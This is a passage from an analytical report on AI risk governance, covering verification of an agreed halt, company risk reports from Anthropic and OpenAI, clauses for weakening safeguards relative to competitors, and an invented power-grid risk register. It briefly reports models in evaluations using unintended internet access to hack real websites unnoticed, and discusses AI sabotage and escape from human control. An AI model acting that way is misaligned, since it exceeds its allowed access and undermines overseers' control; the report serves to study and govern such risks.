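Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that software updates could let some existing chips determine their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country. Checking what chips are doing is harder, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists it as an open research question for an agreed halt.

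Inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see military or commercial secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) cites research that attributes the failure of many arms control treaties to this problem. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI inspectors examine the code on site and report only whether the facility complies. Each side would then have to trust the inspecting AI, which is difficult if the other side helped to build it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the checks needn't be perfect, because a race would be so harmful that states should accept some loss of secrecy. Their argument is persuasive only if leaders in both countries agree on how harmful a race would be.

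The chance of finding a secret project also depends on how long the project takes. If inspectors have a 10% chance each month of finding a project that needs 12 months, they have a 72% chance of finding it before it finishes. If better methods cut the project to four months, the chance falls to 34%.

An agreed limit on computing power would also have to fall over time, because the computing power needed to reproduce a known capability keeps falling. If it falls sixfold a year, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take fewer than 3,000 after two years, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

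Detecting a violation is only useful if the other side can respond to it. Economic sanctions are an obvious penalty, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist for penalties strong enough to outweigh a chance of dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues also expect armed forces to want the capabilities that a halt would ban.

Some agreements might need less enforcement. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side keeps to the pact because leaving would make it worse off. But when the rewards of being first are high, the pact works only for some gaps between the two.

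Sharing safety research is easier still, because neither country wants the other to lose control of its AI. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about *permissive action links*, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and benefited even without a promise in return. The risk is that a rival with better safety methods may feel able to deploy systems it would otherwise have held back.

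Britain wants a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which was still a proposal in early December, would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

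The G20 is a useful place to start because it includes both the United States and China, but its declarations don't bind its members. Independent checks would matter most, and their value would depend on whether they covered unreleased and military systems. Even a successful agreement to keep AI under human control would do little to stop deliberate attacks, since a government can fully control a model while using it to break into another country's power grid.

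## Stating the risk that remains

Patches, chip controls and agreements can shorten the exposure window, but some risk will remain. The person who decides whether to accept it is seldom the one who calculated it. A minister, for example, may have ten minutes to read about the power grid before deciding whether to spend more on it. The assessor therefore needs to state the remaining risk briefly, but precisely enough for someone else to check the statement a year later.

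### What the statement contains

The statement starts with the rival, the capability, the missing defence and the harm. It then gives the likelihood over a stated period as a range, with the assessor's confidence in a separate sentence. It should describe the harm in words as well as score it, because the top impact score has no upper limit.

The assessor should count a countermeasure only if it is already working, or if somebody has paid for it and the work has begun. Suppose the grid operator intends to replace its control software but has not found the money. If the assessor counts the new software, the stated risk falls while every substation stays as vulnerable as before. The minister may then see no reason to provide the money. The assessor should list planned measures separately, with their dates.

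A named person with the power to reduce the remaining risk should be the one to accept it. An energy minister can accept the risk of a blackout because the minister could pay for more engineers instead, whereas the analyst who wrote the estimate can't make that choice. The statement of remaining risk should also list the events that would reopen the assessment, and give a date when the acceptance expires even if none of them happens.

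AI companies now write statements with some of these parts. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, OpenAI promises to document why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. As a safety margin, the company has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when its staff could not rule it out. OpenAI explained in 2025 that an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

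### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company must state the absolute risk that each threat still poses with safeguards in place. It must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report.

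Some events require Anthropic to produce an extra analysis between reports, such as publicly deploying a model that is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Another is discovering that a model in internal use could pose much greater risks of misalignment or of automating research, in which case Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis.

Triggers like these need exact wording. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company broke an earlier version of the policy when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, starting with large technology companies. The dispute is over the meaning of "public release", which Anthropic had not defined. Version 3.4 still lets Anthropic decide which models are "significantly more capable", so outsiders may again disagree about whether a trigger has been met.

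Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, came out in February and covered four threats. The second followed on 14 August. The table compares February's ratings with what Anthropic wrote in August. The August information comes from The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* and, for automated research, a news item on Webull.

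| Threat | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI sabotaging the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI automating research so fast that it upsets the balance of power | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |
| AI helping people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's risk was really low, not very low |
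| AI helping people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Models may help significantly but fall short of a revised threshold |

In February Anthropic concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because it kept the company in a position to do useful things. This states clearly who accepts the risk and why, but the company's leaders were judging a risk that falls mostly on other people. Their summary also gives no probabilities for ratings such as "very low", which one reader could take to mean one in a thousand and another one in a million.

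The ratings also leave out hacking, which is not one of the four threats, so a power grid operator can't use them to judge its exposure to Anthropic's models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found this omission odd.

### Why the misalignment rating rose

Anthropic attributed the higher rating to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". According to The Next Web, Anthropic added that its own arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty. Anthropic also had Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages. The review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

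Raising a rating because of uncertainty mixes up likelihood and confidence, which the British method keeps separate. Nobody can tell from the single word "low" whether Anthropic has come to think a catastrophe is more likely or has just become less sure that it is unlikely.

However, the incidents do affect the likelihood, because Anthropic's case depends partly on its staff noticing dangerous model behaviour. Mowshowitz points out that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs, and hacked real websites in three incidents, before anyone at the company noticed. Staff found out through a large review of old records, which they began only after similar problems at OpenAI. If a company can miss that, its failure to find worse behaviour is weaker evidence that there is none.

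Anthropic corrected its February rating for chemical and biological weapons because its filters against biological weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of suspicious requests. When staff finally searched the transcripts, they found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic said that discovering this gap made it more likely that there were others it did not know about.

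In February the company counted a countermeasure that was not working everywhere. Its staff had not considered that the risk could arise on the contractor platforms. An assessor can make the same mistake with a power grid by recording that the operator has installed a patch without asking whether it covers the substations that a subcontractor runs. For each measure counted, the statement should record who checked it, when, and on which systems.

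Changes to the thresholds make the two reports harder to compare. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups. Since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and the company says its models do not reach this threshold. The new threshold may describe the threat better, but a careful statement would also give the result under the old one.

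The August report helped anyone assessing Anthropic as a rival by disclosing "Model 2", an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that the company did not plan to release. A Chinese assessor who relied on tests of public models would have missed it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company's warning that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". A trigger tied to such a test would stop working just as models became more dangerous, so the assessor should say in advance what will replace the test once most models pass it.

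### What METR found

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research, using some material that Anthropic had not published. METR concluded that the section did not adequately support the "very low" rating.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the answer options and the way the survey framed its questions. To see why sample size matters, suppose a quarter of a company's researchers believe a model could replace them. If the company asks only ten, there is about a 6% chance that all ten say no. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, an error that matters more when there are few answers.

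METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic had reasoned that its model was far from fully automating research, but AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it, which might also be dangerous. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR took Anthropic's planned corrections into account and still found the support inadequate.

The reviewers nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. They relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field. They would probably have disagreed if they had seen only Anthropic's evidence. In a review of Anthropic's separate report on sabotage, METR (2026) also accepted "very low but not negligible" but found several of the supporting claims weak. Its reviewers said they would have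 been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

This is reasonable evidence, but it comes too late to justify the release. Similarly, a minister who signs a statement before a rival gains a capability cannot support it with any months without incident that follow.

### Pointing to what competitors do

Anthropic's policy requires more of its Risk Report if the company judges the absolute risk from AI across the industry to be high and justifies continuing partly on the grounds that its own marginal contribution to that risk is small. The report must then compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

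If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's directors, must also approve the report. Anthropic's known ratings in 2026 were low or very low, so these duties do not seem to have applied yet. Outsiders have good reason to check the rating, because a company that rated the risk as high would face more work and a harder approval. The trust can request an external review, but it had not done so for the August report.

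OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 deals more directly with competitors. It allows the company to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

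The clause was apparently still in force on 28 May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. In August the company was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is unclear whether the clause is still in force.

Companies have sensible reasons for wanting such clauses. If anyone can download a model that finds flaws in power grids, a second company's strict filters may inconvenience honest engineers without stopping attackers. OpenAI argues that a careless competitor limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk. Google DeepMind has argued that some safeguards are worth much less unless the whole industry adopts them. Strict safeguards also cost money and take time, though none of the companies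 gives this as its reason.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI in London, found references to marginal risk relative to competitors in at least six of 13 companies' safety policies. They break the decision to weaken safeguards into three steps:

1. Establish that the competitor's model has crossed the danger threshold.
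2. Establish that it lacks equivalent safeguards.
3. Establish that weakening one's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

A company could go wrong at any of these steps. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold when it released the model in 2025, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, and a model's behaviour may not reveal them. If a company is 80% sure of each step, assuming the earlier ones are right, it is only 51% sure of all three.

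The third step is often the hardest because the remaining risk depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist may not know which model is the least protected, or may find it hard to switch to that model. A terrorist may also get more help from two models with different strengths than from either alone. For accidents, such as harmful medical advice, the danger grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

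Williams and colleagues also worry that standards could slip in small steps. Suppose the total risk of a catastrophe is 1% a year, and five companies weaken their safeguards in turn. Each finds that its change would raise the existing risk by only a tenth, and accepts that. After all five have acted, the total is 1.6%, although no company approved an increase of that size. Measuring each change against a fixed starting point would reveal the cumulative increase.

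OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the competitor slows this process but does not stop it, because the competitor may weaken its own safeguards again. Anthropic's policy has a provision that could strengthen safeguards instead. If a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily to delay a model.

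Williams and colleagues want more scrutiny of these clauses but do not call for a ban. They note that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. They also warn companies that weakening a safeguard could increase their legal liability, since they could no longer call any resulting harm unforeseeable.

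A residual-risk statement should give the total risk, not the marginal risk. A grid operator facing three hostile models that can break into its systems needs to know the danger from all three, even if the third added almost nothing to it. Marginal risk can help a company decide whether one more safeguard is worth adding.

### The register entry for the power grid

In the invented grid example, the rival would be able to attack in about seven months and the defences would be ready in about 12. Now suppose the operator brings its defences forward by four months and chip controls delay the rival by two. The average dates become month 9 for the rival and month 8 for the defences, so the average gap is −1 month. The standard deviation is still five months, which gives

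chance of a gap = Φ(−1/5) = 42%

expected exposure = −1 × 0.42 + 5 × 0.39 = 1.5 months

If the yearly chance of attack is 5% while the grid is exposed, the chance of an attack during the gap is about 0.6%. The table shows how much each measure contributes.

| Measures counted | Chance of a gap | Expected exposure | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 5.4 months | 2.3% |
| Rival delayed by 2 months | 73% | 3.8 months | 1.6% |
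| Defences ready 4 months sooner | 58% | 2.5 months | 1.1% |
| Both | 42% | 1.5 months | 0.6% |

An average gap of 1.5 months could mislead the minister. There is a 58% chance of no gap, but if there is one, it lasts 3.6 months on average. The chance of a gap longer than six months is 8%. The entry should include these figures because a long gap would need different preparations, such as training more staff to run substations by hand.

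The full entry might look like this, if the assessor starts the clock on 1 December 2026. All its details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | A rival state develops an AI model that can break into the national grid's control systems, and uses it to cut off power before the operator has replaced their software |
| Period | 1 December 2026 to 30 November 2028 |
| Expected dates | Rival able to attack: September 2027, with a standard deviation of three months. Defences ready: August 2027, with a standard deviation of four months |
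| Exposure | 42% chance of a gap. Expected exposure 1.5 months; average length 3.6 months if a gap occurs |
| Risk before countermeasures | 2.3% chance of an attack during the gap |
| Remaining risk | 0.6% chance of an attack during the gap, or 0.1–2.8% if the yearly chance of attack is anywhere from 1% to 20%. 0.16% chance of a national blackout |
| Confidence | Moderate in the date for defences. Low in the rival's date and intent |
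| Harm | Three attacks in four cause regional power cuts (impact score 3). One in four blacks out the country for days, with losses in the tens of billions of pounds (impact score 5) |
| Countermeasures counted | The operator has signed a contract for early delivery of the software, and extra engineers have started work. Chip controls are in force. The chief engineer and the trade ministry checked these on 30 November |
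| Planned, not counted | Staff able to run 12 key substations by hand from May 2027. New backup generators at 30 hospitals by October 2027 |
| Left out | Attacks that succeed despite the new software. Attacks by criminals or other states |
| Accepted by | The energy minister, on 7 December 2026, until 1 June 2027 |
| Reviews | 1 March, 1 June and 2 August 2027 |

The delay from chip controls is the less certain of the two measures, so the minister should also see the risk without it, which is 1.1%. Attacks that get past the new software could also double the remaining risk. On average, the rival would have the capability for about 13 months of the period after the defences were ready. If it kept attacking at the same rate and one attack in ten succeeded, this would add another 0.6%. The operator can reduce the uncertainty about how many attacks would succeed by hiring people to try to break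 into the new system.

The entry would also list its triggers.

| Event | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier falls more than a month behind | The operator's chief engineer | The assessor recalculates within a week, and the minister decides whether to pay for more staff |
| One of the rival's public models gets halfway through a simulated attack on a hardened network | The national AI testing institute | The operator cuts off remote access to substations within two weeks |
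| The government relaxes chip controls | The trade ministry | The assessor removes the two-month delay, and the minister reconsiders the acceptance |
| The yearly chance of an attack rises to 20% | The head of intelligence assessment | The minister decides within a day whether to run key substations by hand |

If the supplier delivers two months late, the defences will be ready, on average, a month after the rival's AI, and the chance of an attack rises to 1.1%. This raises the likelihood score from 2 to 3 on the British scale. The first trigger is set at one month of delay so that the minister still has time to act.

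### A bad entry for the same risk

A hurried official might describe the same situation in eight vague lines.

| Bad entry | Fault |
|---|---|
| Risk: losing the AI race to a hostile power | It names no capability, date or victim, so nobody can tell whether it has happened |
| Likelihood: high, falling to low after mitigation | It gives no period or probability. One reader may take "low" to mean 0.1%, another 10% |
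| Confidence: high | The evidence about the rival's intent is thin, and a single rating hides this |
| Impact: severe | A regional power cut and a lost war could both qualify |
| Mitigations: grid modernisation, chip controls, talks with the rival | It mixes measures already under way with talks that may never start |
| Marginal risk: small, as other states can already do this | The operator has to defend the grid against all of them |
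| Owner: all departments | Nobody in particular has accepted the risk or has to pay for reducing it |
| Review: as required | It doesn't specify what would require a review |

The list of mitigations could do the most damage. If the grid programme had no contract and the chip controls had no effect, the chance of an attack would still be 2.3%, but the minister would read "low" and might spend the money elsewhere.

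The vague wording also protects the official who wrote it. If an attack blacked out the country in October 2027, the official could say that "low" never meant impossible. One attack wouldn't disprove the 0.6% in the better entry either, but the minister could at least ask at the 2 August review whether the new software was running.
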